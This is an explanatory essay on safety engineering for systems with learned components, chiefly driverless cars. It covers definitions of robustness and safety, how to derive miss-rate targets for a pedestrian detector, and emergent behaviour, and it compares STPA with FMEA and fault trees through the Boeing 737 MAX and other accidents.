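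The 2024 slides also identify an open system by the condition *O ∩ E ≠ ∅*, meaning that *O* and *E* share at least one member, but they never define *O*. If *O* stands for outputs or outcomes, it shares no members with a set of pedestrians and vehicles, so the condition could never hold. Holmes and Kannan presumably mean that the car's outputs affect something in *E*.

They define safety as operating within the intended context "without causing harm or leading to unacceptable losses". A loss is unacceptable if an outcome deviates significantly from the stakeholders' criteria, which account for severity and probability.

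For Kannan and Salado, a requirement covers only how the system itself turns inputs into outputs. "The car shall command full braking within 0.2 seconds of detecting a person in its path" is a requirement in this sense, whereas "No pedestrian is hurt" is an outcome that also depends on the pedestrian and the road surface. Because safety is defined by outcomes, meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee that a car is safe, and validation is still needed.

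The safety definition is less precise than its symbols suggest. It limits safety to the intended context, but the same slide requires a system to meet the criteria "under any conditions", which no car could do. The slide also counts malfunctions as hazards. Leveson, whom Holmes and Kannan cite, uses "hazard" in a stricter sense, as *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains. Calling malfunctions hazards directs attention back to broken parts, even though Holmes and Kannan stress that reliable components do not make a system safe.

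### The stalled robotaxis

Holmes and Kannan apply their definition of robustness to the incident in which a dozen Cruise robotaxis stalled. They give no date or source for it, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

They consider two functions. The obstacle detection function should detect a person who suddenly blocks the taxi, without raising false alarms. The navigation function should use GPS coordinates, road conditions and traffic signals to guide the taxi past the person while keeping to the planned route.

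Suppose somebody deliberately stands in front of a taxi and it stops. The taxi detected the person and braked correctly, so it may be perfectly robust when judged as a closed system. It is not robust as an open system, because the desired outcome is to carry passengers safely and efficiently, and the taxi is standing still. Safety is a separate matter, because stopping protected the person but a dozen stationary taxis could delay an ambulance. Whether that delay counts as an unacceptable loss depends on the stakeholders' criteria.

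Holmes and Kannan blur this distinction when they say that a robust taxi service achieves its outcome "without causing accidents or delays". If robustness rules out accidents, no robust system can be unsafe, yet one of their aims is to separate safety from the R3+ qualities. They could do so by defining robustness in terms of a particular kind of performance, such as completed trips, and including harm only in the definition of safety.

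### Three difficult cases

A car that drives at walking pace in a private car park and stops whenever it is unsure might never hurt anyone, but it might complete only 60 of every 100 trips. Most people would call this car safe but unreliable, and it would also count as safe under a definition based on harmful outcomes. It would be unsafe under the Royal Society's definition, because it does not reliably do its job. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) defines robustness as how likely a system is to fail and resiliency as whether it can fail safely. By those definitions, the car has poor robustness and good resiliency.

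A speed controller can be reliable, robust and resilient but have a harmful setpoint, which is the target value a controller is designed to maintain. A controller that holds a car at 100 kilometres per hour uphill, in a headwind and after one of its sensors fails, and that recovers from a power cut within a second, has all three qualities under almost any definition. If the road passes a school where children cross, these qualities make an accident more likely, because a less reliable controller might have failed and let the car slow down.

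*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls robustness "often necessary but not sufficient for safety", but here robustness adds to the danger. Under the open-system definition, the controller is robust if a steady speed is the only desired outcome, but not if the children's safety is also one.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* takes Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety and applies it to AI. The hesitant car and the speed controller both fit this lesson.

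The hardest case is a stop that is itself hazardous. Holmes and Kannan imagine a car whose sensors develop a problem in a busy intersection. They say a resilient car would use another sensor or stop safely, but stopping there may not be safe. The problem is even clearer if the car stops on a level crossing. Its brake commands and final state are the same as in the car park, and the only difference is that *E* now includes trains. The best argument for defining safety on outcomes is that outputs and states are not enough to tell these two stops apart.

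Those outcomes have to include ones that could have happened but didn't. If no train comes, the car drives off without harming anyone, but it was lucky rather than safe. The stakeholders' criteria can account for this because they cover probability as well as severity, provided someone estimates how often trains pass.

### Does set theory guarantee completeness?

Holmes and Kannan claim that set theory "guarantees a complete and consistent problem space". They use "problem space" to mean a structured description of the needs, requirements and desired outcomes. They give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a poor one. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically adjusted the stabiliser to compensate. The software relied on a single sensor and could take control without the pilots' knowledge. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.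 Holmes and Kannan blame the crashes on too little thought about how MCAS would interact with real flight conditions and pilots' responses.

Formal notation can help with part of this problem. If engineers formally record which requirements address which listed hazards, a computer can find every listed hazard that no requirement addresses and every requirement that addresses no listed hazard. It can also help expose conflicts between requirements. For example, a vehicle cannot obey both "stop whenever a person blocks the way" and "never stop on a level crossing" if it is on a crossing and someone is standing in its way just beyond the rails. These checks are valuable on a project with thousands of requirements.

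The set of listed hazards, *H*, is complete if it equals *H\**, the set of all hazards that exist. Engineers can write *H = H\** as a goal, but they cannot use set theory to find out what *H\** contains. If nobody lists the hazard of pilots struggling against software they do not know is active, every check on the other hazards can still pass. Finding unlisted hazards takes knowledge of aircraft, pilots and streets, and methods that prompt people to use it.

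Set theory does not guarantee consistency either, since people can write contradictions in symbols as easily as in words. Some contradictions stay hidden until somebody adds facts about the world. Kannan and Salado give the example of a stakeholder who wants faster-than-light travel and a finished product within five years. These wishes are logically compatible and conflict only when physics is taken into account. Similarly, "stop for anyone in the way" and "keep the traffic moving" may look compatible until an engineer adds that some people will block robotaxis on purpose.

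Kannan and Salado make a more limited claim than the 2024 slides. They call a set of needs *N* valid for a set of goals *G* if believing that all the needs are met entails believing that all the goals are met, written *B(N) ⊨ B(G)*. Not believing that all the needs are met must also entail not believing that all the goals are met. Validity is therefore relative to stated goals and to somebody's beliefs, so a set of needs can meet the definition and still omit a harm that no stakeholder mentioned. They also distinguish people's real needs from the written model of them, and treat success in the field as the ultimate test.

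Formal work can expose a mistake because each step is written out, as Kannan and Salado's own theorems show. One theorem states that contradictory requirements can never be valid. Another states that if the stakeholders' needs contradict each other, any requirements are valid, including contradictory ones. The theorems contradict each other when both the needs and the requirements are contradictory. The error appears to be in the proof about needs, which relies on the fact that contradictory needs imply anything, but Kannan and Salado's definition of validity requires the requirements to imply the needs, not the reverse.

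### What Holmes and Kannan left for later

In 2024, Holmes and Kannan formally defined only one of the R3+ qualities, robustness, and their definition is mostly prose with symbols attached. They left reliability, resilience and antifragility to a journal paper, which does not appear to have been published by December 2026. They also planned more axioms and theorems, and Kannan's 2025 paper with Salado provides some, but for verification and validation.

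The missing definitions would have to settle questions that the 2024 outline leaves open. The definition of resilience credited to Zissis limits both degradation during a disruption and recovery time, whereas the outline includes the speed of recovery but sets no explicit limit on degradation. Antifragility creates a separate problem for assurance, because a car that changes itself after each shock differs from the one engineers tested.

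Holmes and Kannan also postponed a "fundamental safety metric". A single number would have to combine very different harms, and somebody would have to decide how a delayed ambulance compares with a broken leg. The National Academies committee expects metrics to differ from system to system and says general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety. It is especially doubtful about measuring the safety of a learned component alone, and considers meaningful safety metrics for the model itself "nearly impossible to develop" if the system cannot recognise when it has left its operational design domain.

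## How can safety requirements be set for a component that learns from data?

Safety depends on the whole car and its surroundings, but the people who train the pedestrian-detection network still need a requirement for the network itself. The supplier of a conventional part works to a written specification, which for brakes might give the stopping distance at each speed on wet and dry roads. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for what counts as a pedestrian. A rule about upright figures with two legs would exclude wheelchair users and include shop mannequins. People recognize pedestrians easily, but they cannot write down how they do it.

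Developers use examples instead of a rule to specify what a learned component should do. The National Academies committee regards the training examples as the component's specification. Each labelled image gives the correct output for one input, and the training algorithm has to infer the outputs for all other inputs. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples will get an output between their labels. A network that detects a woman at 20 and 30 metres should also detect her at 25 metres, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

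An accuracy requirement, such as finding 97 per cent of pedestrians, does not close the gap that Habli calls under-specificity and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) calls the "semantic gap". A component that meets the requirement can still overlook objects, as *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) points out, and the requirement does not specify which pedestrians the component may miss. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas says that 95 or 97 per cent may satisfy machine learning researchers but falls far short of what critical systems need. Engineers have to start from the harm that misses could cause to work out how many are acceptable for a particular car.

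### From the hazard to a target for the detector

The hazard is that the car moves towards a person in its path without slowing down. Suppose society tolerates at most 10⁻⁷ such collisions per hour of driving, or one in ten million hours, and this is the system requirement. The engineers then need to know how often the car must brake for someone, which depends on its operational design domain. On the streets where this car may drive, a person steps into its path once every ten hours.

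Ten million hours therefore contain a million demands, and only one of them can be allowed to end in a collision. If the engineers cautiously assume that nobody jumps out of the way, braking must fail on no more than one in a million demands (10⁻⁶). A network working alone would have to meet that target. If the car also has an independent backup, such as a radar-triggered brake, that fails on only 1 per cent of the demands the network misses, the network can be allowed to miss up to one in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴).

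| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tolerated collisions | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Demands | 0.1 per hour |
| Tolerated braking failures | 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per demand |
| Share of the detector's misses on which the backup also fails | 0.01 |
| Tolerated detector misses | 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per demand |

The sum is simple, but someone has to justify each number in it. The backup's 1 per cent has to hold for the people the network misses, who may be the hardest for any sensor to detect. The sum also allocates the whole risk budget to missed detections, leaving none for other causes, such as worn brakes. If the maker extends the service to a shopping district where people step out once an hour, the network's target tightens to 10⁻⁵, even though the network is unchanged.

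Next, the engineers divide the operational design domain into scenarios and work out what the car must do in each. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) do this in *What's Really Different with AI?* for a hypothetical car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The dangerous behaviour is to stay in lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop. They find that the car cannot predict the movements of a person it cannot see, and that its specification did not mention hidden areas. They therefore require the car to represent such areas and to respond to people who may emerge from them. The resulting requirement for the network is that its training data "must contain labeled occluded areas".

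Anyone can trace that data requirement back to the hazard, which is its main strength. But it specifies no quantity, so a dataset with a single labelled hidden area would satisfy it. A useful requirement also has to state how accurate a detection must be. In an example cited in *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), the rule that a car must stop for pedestrians on a crossing led to a requirement to locate them to within 50 centimetres.

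*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) proposes deriving such tolerances by working backwards from the controller. Let *S* be the set of safe states. The engineers compute *wp(controller)(S)*, the set of descriptions of the street that would lead the controller to keep the car in *S*. The network must then satisfy *perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)* whenever the car is in a safe state *x*. A description that puts a pedestrian 30 centimetres too far left may belong to this set, but one that omits her does not. Rueß and Burton acknowledge that the method will not be feasible without better simplified models of the street. Engineers would also still need the probability target, because the network must meet this condition every time and no learned detector will.

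These steps are not yet routine. According to Nolte and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, requires vehicle-level safety analyses but gives no specific method for connecting them to the learned component. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) calls systematically specifying traceable requirements one of the most significant challenges in the field.

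### Why accuracy per image does not give this figure

The target of 10⁻⁴ applies to demands, but developers usually measure a detector image by image. Suppose the car takes ten images in the time available, and the detector fails the demand only if it misses the person in all ten. A detector that misses the person in 1 per cent of images would fail on 10⁻²⁰ of demands if its misses were independent. With the same accuracy per image, it would fail on 10⁻² of demands, a hundred times the target, if it missed certain people in every image and never missed anyone else.

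Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Successive images show nearly the same scene, and a network with fixed parameters tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misses someone in a dark coat against a dark hedge in one image, it will probably miss them again in the next image a tenth of a second later.

Salay and colleagues worked through this problem for a car approaching a stopped car, with a detector that reads laser scans at ten frames a second. Tracking software keeps track of the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. In the worst case, five more missed frames then interrupt the braking long enough to cause a crash. Salay and colleagues therefore asked how likely the detector was to miss at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach, counting only misses of the vehicle directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*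 (2025) reuses the counts of nine and five missed frames.

The detector's miss rate was 5.2 per cent in 1,479 ordinary test frames, which the team raised to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. Assuming independent misses, they calculated a probability of at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. For crowded scenes the result was 2.06 × 10⁻³, about 180 times higher, even though the measured miss rate was slightly lower. The team had only 67 crowded frames, so they had to allow for far more sampling error. Crowded scenes made up about 4 per cent of the data but contributed almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk, mostly because of this uncertainty.

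Salay and colleagues accept that it is a poor assumption to treat misses in different frames as independent for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed this way, the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the probability of a crash would rise to at least 10⁻³ per approach, nearly 90 times their figure for ordinary scenes. They propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars, which is sensible but requires knowing which cars are unusual to the detector.

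The same difficulty affects a more recent method from aviation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the method to a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs as they taxi. Under the safety assessment, the system may overlook a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time leave time for 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai concludes that the network may miss the sign in up to 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the system would overlook about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the limit. If they all fell on the same signs, it would overlook one in ten, 500 times the limit.

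Pai admits that successive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence because the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the system on realistic image sequences. Pai also says that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, which is true only if the misses are independent. The method is still usable because Pai keeps the original limit per taxi operation as a separate requirement, so a network that repeats its mistakes could pass the test on single images and still fail the test on whole sequences. The equivalent requirement for the driverless car is that, in at least 9,999 of 10,000 demands, the detector reports a person early enough for the car to stop. Working out how many demands engineers would have to test to show that the detector meets this requirement is a separate problem.

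### What the data must contain

If the data are the specification, engineers need requirements for the data too. The data cannot cover every possible situation. Rueß and Burton consider describing the surroundings by *n* yes-or-no features, such as rain or a parked van, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a million for twenty features. The National Academies committee would instead have designers specify how many examples each scenario needs and how those examples must vary.

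To estimate how much data the network needs to meet its target, the designers collect a small dataset and plot a learning curve, which relates the network's accuracy to the number of training examples. If the target would take too much data, they can accept more errors from the network and handle them elsewhere in the car. In the pedestrian example, the backup means the developers don't have to train a network that is a hundred times better. More data also cannot help a camera see through a van, so the car should drive more slowly when a van blocks its view.

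Rare cases need their own targets because training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. If wheelchair users account for one demand in 1,000, a network that misses 10 per cent of them uses up the entire allowance of 10⁻⁴, even if it never misses anyone else. If they account for only one demand in 20,000, the network could miss every one of them and still meet the overall target, though few people would call that car safe for wheelchair users. The committee wants learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operational domain, which would rule out this result.

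The labels matter as much as the images. People draw a box around each object and name what is inside, and they sometimes omit a box or put it in the wrong place. If they overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the network could miss more pedestrians than a target of one in 10,000 allows without the error showing up in tests against those labels, especially because people and networks may both struggle with the same dim figures. The committee recommends that a separate team write its own data requirements for verification. Agreement between the two teams' requirements would suggest that both are sound.

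Engineers also need data from outside the operational domain, so that the car can detect when it has left. Unfamiliar kinds of object are harder to plan for, because once developers have collected examples, they will usually want to train on them, and the objects are then no longer unfamiliar.

Schnitzer and colleagues turn concerns like these into requirements that a component either meets or fails, using a driverless regional train as their example. They break "lack of robustness" down into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain, until engineers can measure performance in each. Where no measurement exists, as with the choice of network design, they suggest that a set number of independent experts approve the reasons for the choice. They also warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, because their effect on the whole system may be unclear. This warning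 also applies to the 10⁻⁴ target, because its reliability depends on the estimates used to set it.

### Shortcuts and causes

Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. Test images from the same source would also show bears in snow. Engineers are more likely to find such a shortcut if they alter the backgrounds and check whether the system's answers change.

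Shortcuts are especially harmful when the target is set per demand. For example, a detector that relies on zebra crossings may miss a person who crosses elsewhere, and may do so in every image of the approach.

A more ambitious remedy is to make the network rely only on causal features. A person's outline appears in an image because the person is there, whereas the stripes of a crossing appear whether or not anyone is there. The committee wants a guarantee that every relationship the network learns has a causal basis. Researchers have shown how to learn causally sound representations, but their methods often need controlled interventions, such as recording the same street with and without the same person. Nobody can responsibly stage this with children and moving cars. Developers can simulate it instead, but the network may then learn quirks of the simulator. Relying only on causal features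 may also reduce average accuracy, because people are more common at crossings and the stripes therefore help predict where they are.

### Collecting data where the network fails

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, wants developers to search for dangerous cases, whereas most gather as much data as they can and hope that it covers them. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a training loop that begins with real data and a simulator. A second statistical model estimates where the neural network is uncertain or close to a hazard, the simulator generates examples there, and the developers retrain the network. They repeat this until the network meets its targets.

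Dietterich presents results from AdvSim, a 2023 method for finding dangerous traffic situations. It takes a recorded drive, changes the paths of one or more other vehicles, simulates the laser scans the car would receive, and keeps the changes that cause the worst driving. These changes raised collisions by 376 per cent. After the developers retrained the system on the original data plus the new cases, it still collided in 17.7 per cent of cases. Because the method seeks out collisions, this figure does not estimate risk on the road. The results are evidence that targeted data help, but not that the loop ever reaches a target such as 10⁻⁴. Dietterich lists the gain from further rounds as "to be determined".

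Dietterich also proposes a direct check on the smoothness assumption. For two neighbouring training examples *x₁* and *x₂*, and a mixing proportion *α* between 0 and 1, engineers look for the largest value of

|*f*(*αx₁* + (1 − *α*)*x₂*) − (*αf*(*x₁*) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x₂*))|

This is the distance between the network's output *f* and a straight line between its outputs for the two examples. Where the distance is large, they obtain a new labelled example and retrain. Blending two street photographs pixel by pixel would produce a double exposure, so Dietterich would blend descriptions of the scenes, such as each person's position and speed. He demonstrates the idea on a simple curve and cautions that the current method of computing the distance may not scale.

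Data chosen in this way no longer reflect how often each situation occurs, so engineers must correct for this when they estimate risk. If a situation makes up a tenth of the simulated cases but only one in 10,000 real ones, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Dietterich reports a 2024 test of this approach on a runway detector. The search placed 57.2 per cent of its samples in regions where the detector failed, compared with 0.6 per cent for random sampling. After correction, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 per cent, close to the random-sampling result.

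### Can engineers separate the open world from AI?

Nolte and colleagues think much of the difficulty blamed on AI comes from the open world. A car with hand-written vision software would also meet hidden children and unpredictable cyclists. They therefore want engineers to analyse how the car should behave before considering the technology inside it, and to treat the neural network's data and performance as a separate source of risk. One analysis of behaviour could then serve several safety standards, and engineers would be less likely to overlook a simple remedy such as slowing down beside parked vans.

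The separation works well for the child behind the van, because any car has to allow for people hidden from view. It also works for the zebra-crossing shortcut, where the street contains nothing unfamiliar and the fault is entirely in what the network learned.

Assigning each risk to either the environment or the component works less well when people start riding a new kind of electric unicycle. How much this change matters depends on the component. A conventional radar brake that reacts to any large obstacle might still stop for the riders, while a network trained on people walking might miss them in every image. If riders account for one demand in 1,000 and the network misses a tenth of them, missed riders make up 10⁻⁴ of all demands. That risk depends on both how common riders are and how often the network misses them, so engineers cannot assign it to the street or the network alone.

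In 2022, Rueß and Burton also distinguished the difficulty of the task from the limits of the technique, but called the two "closely interrelated". Nolte and colleagues also accept that an open world makes it harder to judge whether training data are representative. Their case study is hypothetical, so it cannot show that making this distinction saves work or helps find more hazards.

Salay and colleagues' safety argument offers better support for a modest version of the idea. It treats dangerous driving situations separately from the conditions that make detection hard, such as crowding. Developers who retrain the detector need to recalculate its miss rates, but most of the argument stays the same. This does not hold if the maker programs the car to avoid busy roads because its detector performs badly there, since the choice of detector then affects how often each situation arises.

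Engineers can therefore reasonably analyse the street before the network, provided that they revisit the street analysis after each retraining. The hazard of hitting a pedestrian will not have changed, but the new network may fail to detect different pedestrians than the old one did.

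## How can harmful emergent behaviour be found before deployment?

A driverless car can hurt someone even if its detector, braking software and brakes all meet their requirements. The danger then comes from how these parts interact with one another, the people nearby and the street, and no test of a single part will reveal it. The research agendas call this emergent behaviour, but "emergent" has three meanings, and engineers who confuse them may look for the danger in the wrong place.

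### Three meanings of "emergent"

In systems engineering, an emergent property, such as a traffic jam, belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* treats safety as emergent and gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers may remove some bias from the software's outputs. But if police officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, and developers retrain the software on those arrests, this loop between software, officers and data brings the discrimination back.

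Another definition depends on what the designers expected. Hugues and Cancila (2022) adopt it in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, where a property is emergent if it was not in the original test specifications. A behaviour would therefore stop being emergent once somebody wrote a test for it, even if the system stayed the same.

Machine learning researchers also call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes about 3 per cent of tasks, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes about 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look as if a new ability has suddenly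 appeared.

Safety analysis needs the systems engineering meaning of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that arises from interactions and need not be surprising. Even a familiar interaction, such as a truck turning across a car's path, can cause harm. A new ability in a larger model is a change in one component, so engineers have reason to repeat the analysis of the whole system.

### Why methods that start from failures miss interactions

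In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers score each way a part could fail for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. In fault tree analysis, they trace an unwanted event back to its causes and combine the probabilities of those causes. If an accident needs two independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, its calculated probability is 1 in a million.

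Both methods would have struggled to find the behaviour that contributed to a crash at Warsaw in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in a crosswind on a wet runway. The aircraft's software used the weight on each main landing gear leg and the speed of the wheels to detect whether it had landed. One side touched down first and the wheels slid on the water, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust for nine seconds. By then the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Thomas (2018), who uses the crash to teach hazard analysis, stresses that the software worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

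An FMEA of the weight sensor would cover what happens if the sensor breaks or sticks, but the sensor did neither. An analyst could draw a fault tree for "no reverse thrust after touchdown", but the tree would miss this landing if it included only broken parts. Multiplying the probabilities of a crosswind and a wet runway would also be misleading, because the two often occur together.

A careful analyst can add interactions to either method, and some versions of FMEA cover software errors. But neither method does much to prompt the analyst to look for them. FMEA also considers only one cause of an effect at a time, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. According to a presentation published by INCOSE, FMEA includes failures that harm nobody, STPA includes harmful scenarios in which nothing fails, and several methods cover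 failures that cause harm.

### STPA and the Boeing 737 MAX

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats an accident as a failure of control. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the method's four steps. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a small adjustable wing at the tail.

**The analysts define losses and hazards.** A loss is the destruction of something stakeholders value, such as the lives of the people on board. The analysts list only hazards that Boeing's designers can do something about, so they exclude terrain such as mountains. The two relevant hazards are that the aircraft descends when the pilots don't intend it to, and that its nose rises so far that the wings lose lift and it stalls.

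The analysts **model the control structure** by drawing a diagram of every controller, whether human, software or organisation, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Regulators are at the top, above Boeing, which influences pilots through manuals and training. The pilots and MCAS both control the stabiliser. MCAS received its feedback from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The pilots had their instruments, but nothing indicated that MCAS was active, and before the first crash Boeing had left the software out of their manual. The diagram would therefore already show that the pilots shared control of the stabiliser with software they didn't know about.

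Drawing the feedback separately from the commands can expose other problems. Hugues and Cancila recount that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stayed open after receiving a command to close. The control panel displayed the command instead of the valve's position, so the operators made decisions based on false information.

To find **unsafe control actions**, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for MCAS's command to push the nose down.

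| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | MCAS does nothing as the wing approaches a stall | Stall |
| It comes when it should not | MCAS pushes the nose down when the wing's angle is normal | Unintended descent |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | MCAS pushes the nose down after the pilots have already lowered it | Unintended descent |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | MCAS goes on pushing after the wing's angle has returned to normal | Unintended descent |

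A complete entry includes the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the hazard. For example, "MCAS commands the nose down when the wing's angle is normal and the aircraft is near the ground, which causes an unintended descent." The context is essential because the same command could save an aircraft that is approaching a stall.

The analysts trace the control loop to find what could cause this unsafe command. The sensor could report too high an angle, as it did on both fatal flights, and MCAS had no second reading to expose the error. MCAS could also repeat the command after the pilots had countered it. The pilots might not recognise what was happening, partly because the faulty sensor also triggered other warnings.

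Each cause leads to a requirement. MCAS should compare two sensors and stay inactive if they disagree. It should activate only once for each high reading, and the pilots should always be able to overpower it. Boeing's redesigned software, which the US aviation regulator approved in 2020, meets all three requirements. Pilots must also know about MCAS and train for its failure.

These causes are easy to find in hindsight, so the example does not prove that STPA would have prevented the two crashes. Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The NTSB found in 2019 that they had assumed pilots would respond correctly, and had not tested that response with all the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The crucial question was therefore what the pilots would understand, and analysts have to ask this in STPA's last step.

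The 737 MAX crashes involved a faulty sensor, but Thomas (2024) gives an example of a crash in which every part could be working correctly. A spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold during descent, and the computer receives a signal that they have touched the ground. The computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the lander crashes. The unsafe command is "disable the thrusters", the context is "in the air", and the cause is a misleading signal from a working sensor.

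For the driverless car, one unsafe control action is that the braking software gives no command when a person is in the way. One cause is that the neural network did not detect the person. Analysts could trace an error in ordinary code to the faulty line, but with a neural network they usually have to stop at the missed detection and write a requirement for the training data, the car's speed or a separate check.

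In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and an image generator. They concluded that the main steps still work but need adapting, partly because some models are opaque and some act without a person approving each decision. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most capable general-purpose models.

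STPA has no step for estimating how likely or severe each hazard is. Analysts can use it to identify missed pedestrians as a hazard, but not to work out the detector's maximum acceptable miss rate, such as one in 10,000.

### Does STPA find more hazards?

The best controlled comparison of safety analysis methods is more than a decade old and did not involve AI. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance, using a different one of three methods for each system. The researchers then pooled the safety requirements from all three methods and calculated the share that each method had found.

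| Method | Average share of the pooled requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44 per cent | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33 per cent | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23 per cent | 88 minutes |

The differences in the shares were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports. STPA also took longer, and per hour of work it found about 23 per cent of the pool, compared with about 21 per cent for FMEA, so much of its advantage over FMEA may come from the extra time. The pool is also a weak measure, because it leaves out any requirement that every group missed. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts might have got different results.

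Sulaman and colleagues found a less favourable result for STPA when they compared it with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system. Their diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, nine only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Their detailed list shows 11 found only by STPA, apparently because two of its other hazards each match two FMEA entries. Counting each match once gives 30 hazards, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA 19. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, and FMEA found no interaction hazard that STPA had missed. But a team using only STPA would have missed eight hazards. They conclude that the two methods gave similar results.

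Other reports are harder to weigh. In slides on the use of STPA for subsea equipment, Kim cites a 2014 study in which Japan's space agency tried the method on an unmanned spacecraft. STPA found everything in the agency's fault tree analysis, as well as additional design flaws and software errors. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared these methods on automatic emergency braking, but they judged how acceptable and applicable each one was rather than how many hazards it finds.

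The closest comparison on an AI-based system is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators. Each method produced 22 entries for the preparation of training data. For the image model combined with its filters, FMEA produced 14 entries and STPA produced 16.

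STPA and FMEA differed more in which problems they found than in how many. Both identified the risk that filters remove too much or too little. STPA also identified possible communication problems between teams. For example, the responsible-AI team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. An FMEA of the filters alone would probably miss this problem.

This was a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. The same lead author carried out both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering. Nobody checked which of the predicted problems later occurred.

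These studies suggest that STPA prompts analysts to consider interactions and organisational causes that FMEA and fault trees tend to miss, but that it can also miss hazards that FMEA finds. None of the studies is a controlled test showing that STPA finds more hazards in a system with a learned component. An engineer with enough time has good reason to use both STPA and FMEA.

### Hazard analysis by language models

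STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and language models could reduce it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* tried using ChatGPT for STPA in 2023. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy compared with analyses built by people. Because this comparison measures agreement with people, it cannot reveal hazards that the people also missed.

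A newer tool, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), tries to make the analysis more complete. A language model lists the losses, hazards and controllers. Ordinary software then creates four blank entries for each command, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

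Those totals are weak evidence of quality, because a long list can contain repetitions and unimportant cases. Even two lists are difficult to compare. An early version of the tool reported 100 per cent disagreement between analyses because the models had given the same controllers different names.

The completeness of the tool's analysis also depends on the model's list of controllers and commands. If the list for the 737 MAX omitted the pilots' manual, the software would create no entries about it, and the analysis would still look complete. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) acknowledges that, to its authors' knowledge, no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard. Language models can do much of the tedious work, but people who know the system still have to check the control structure.

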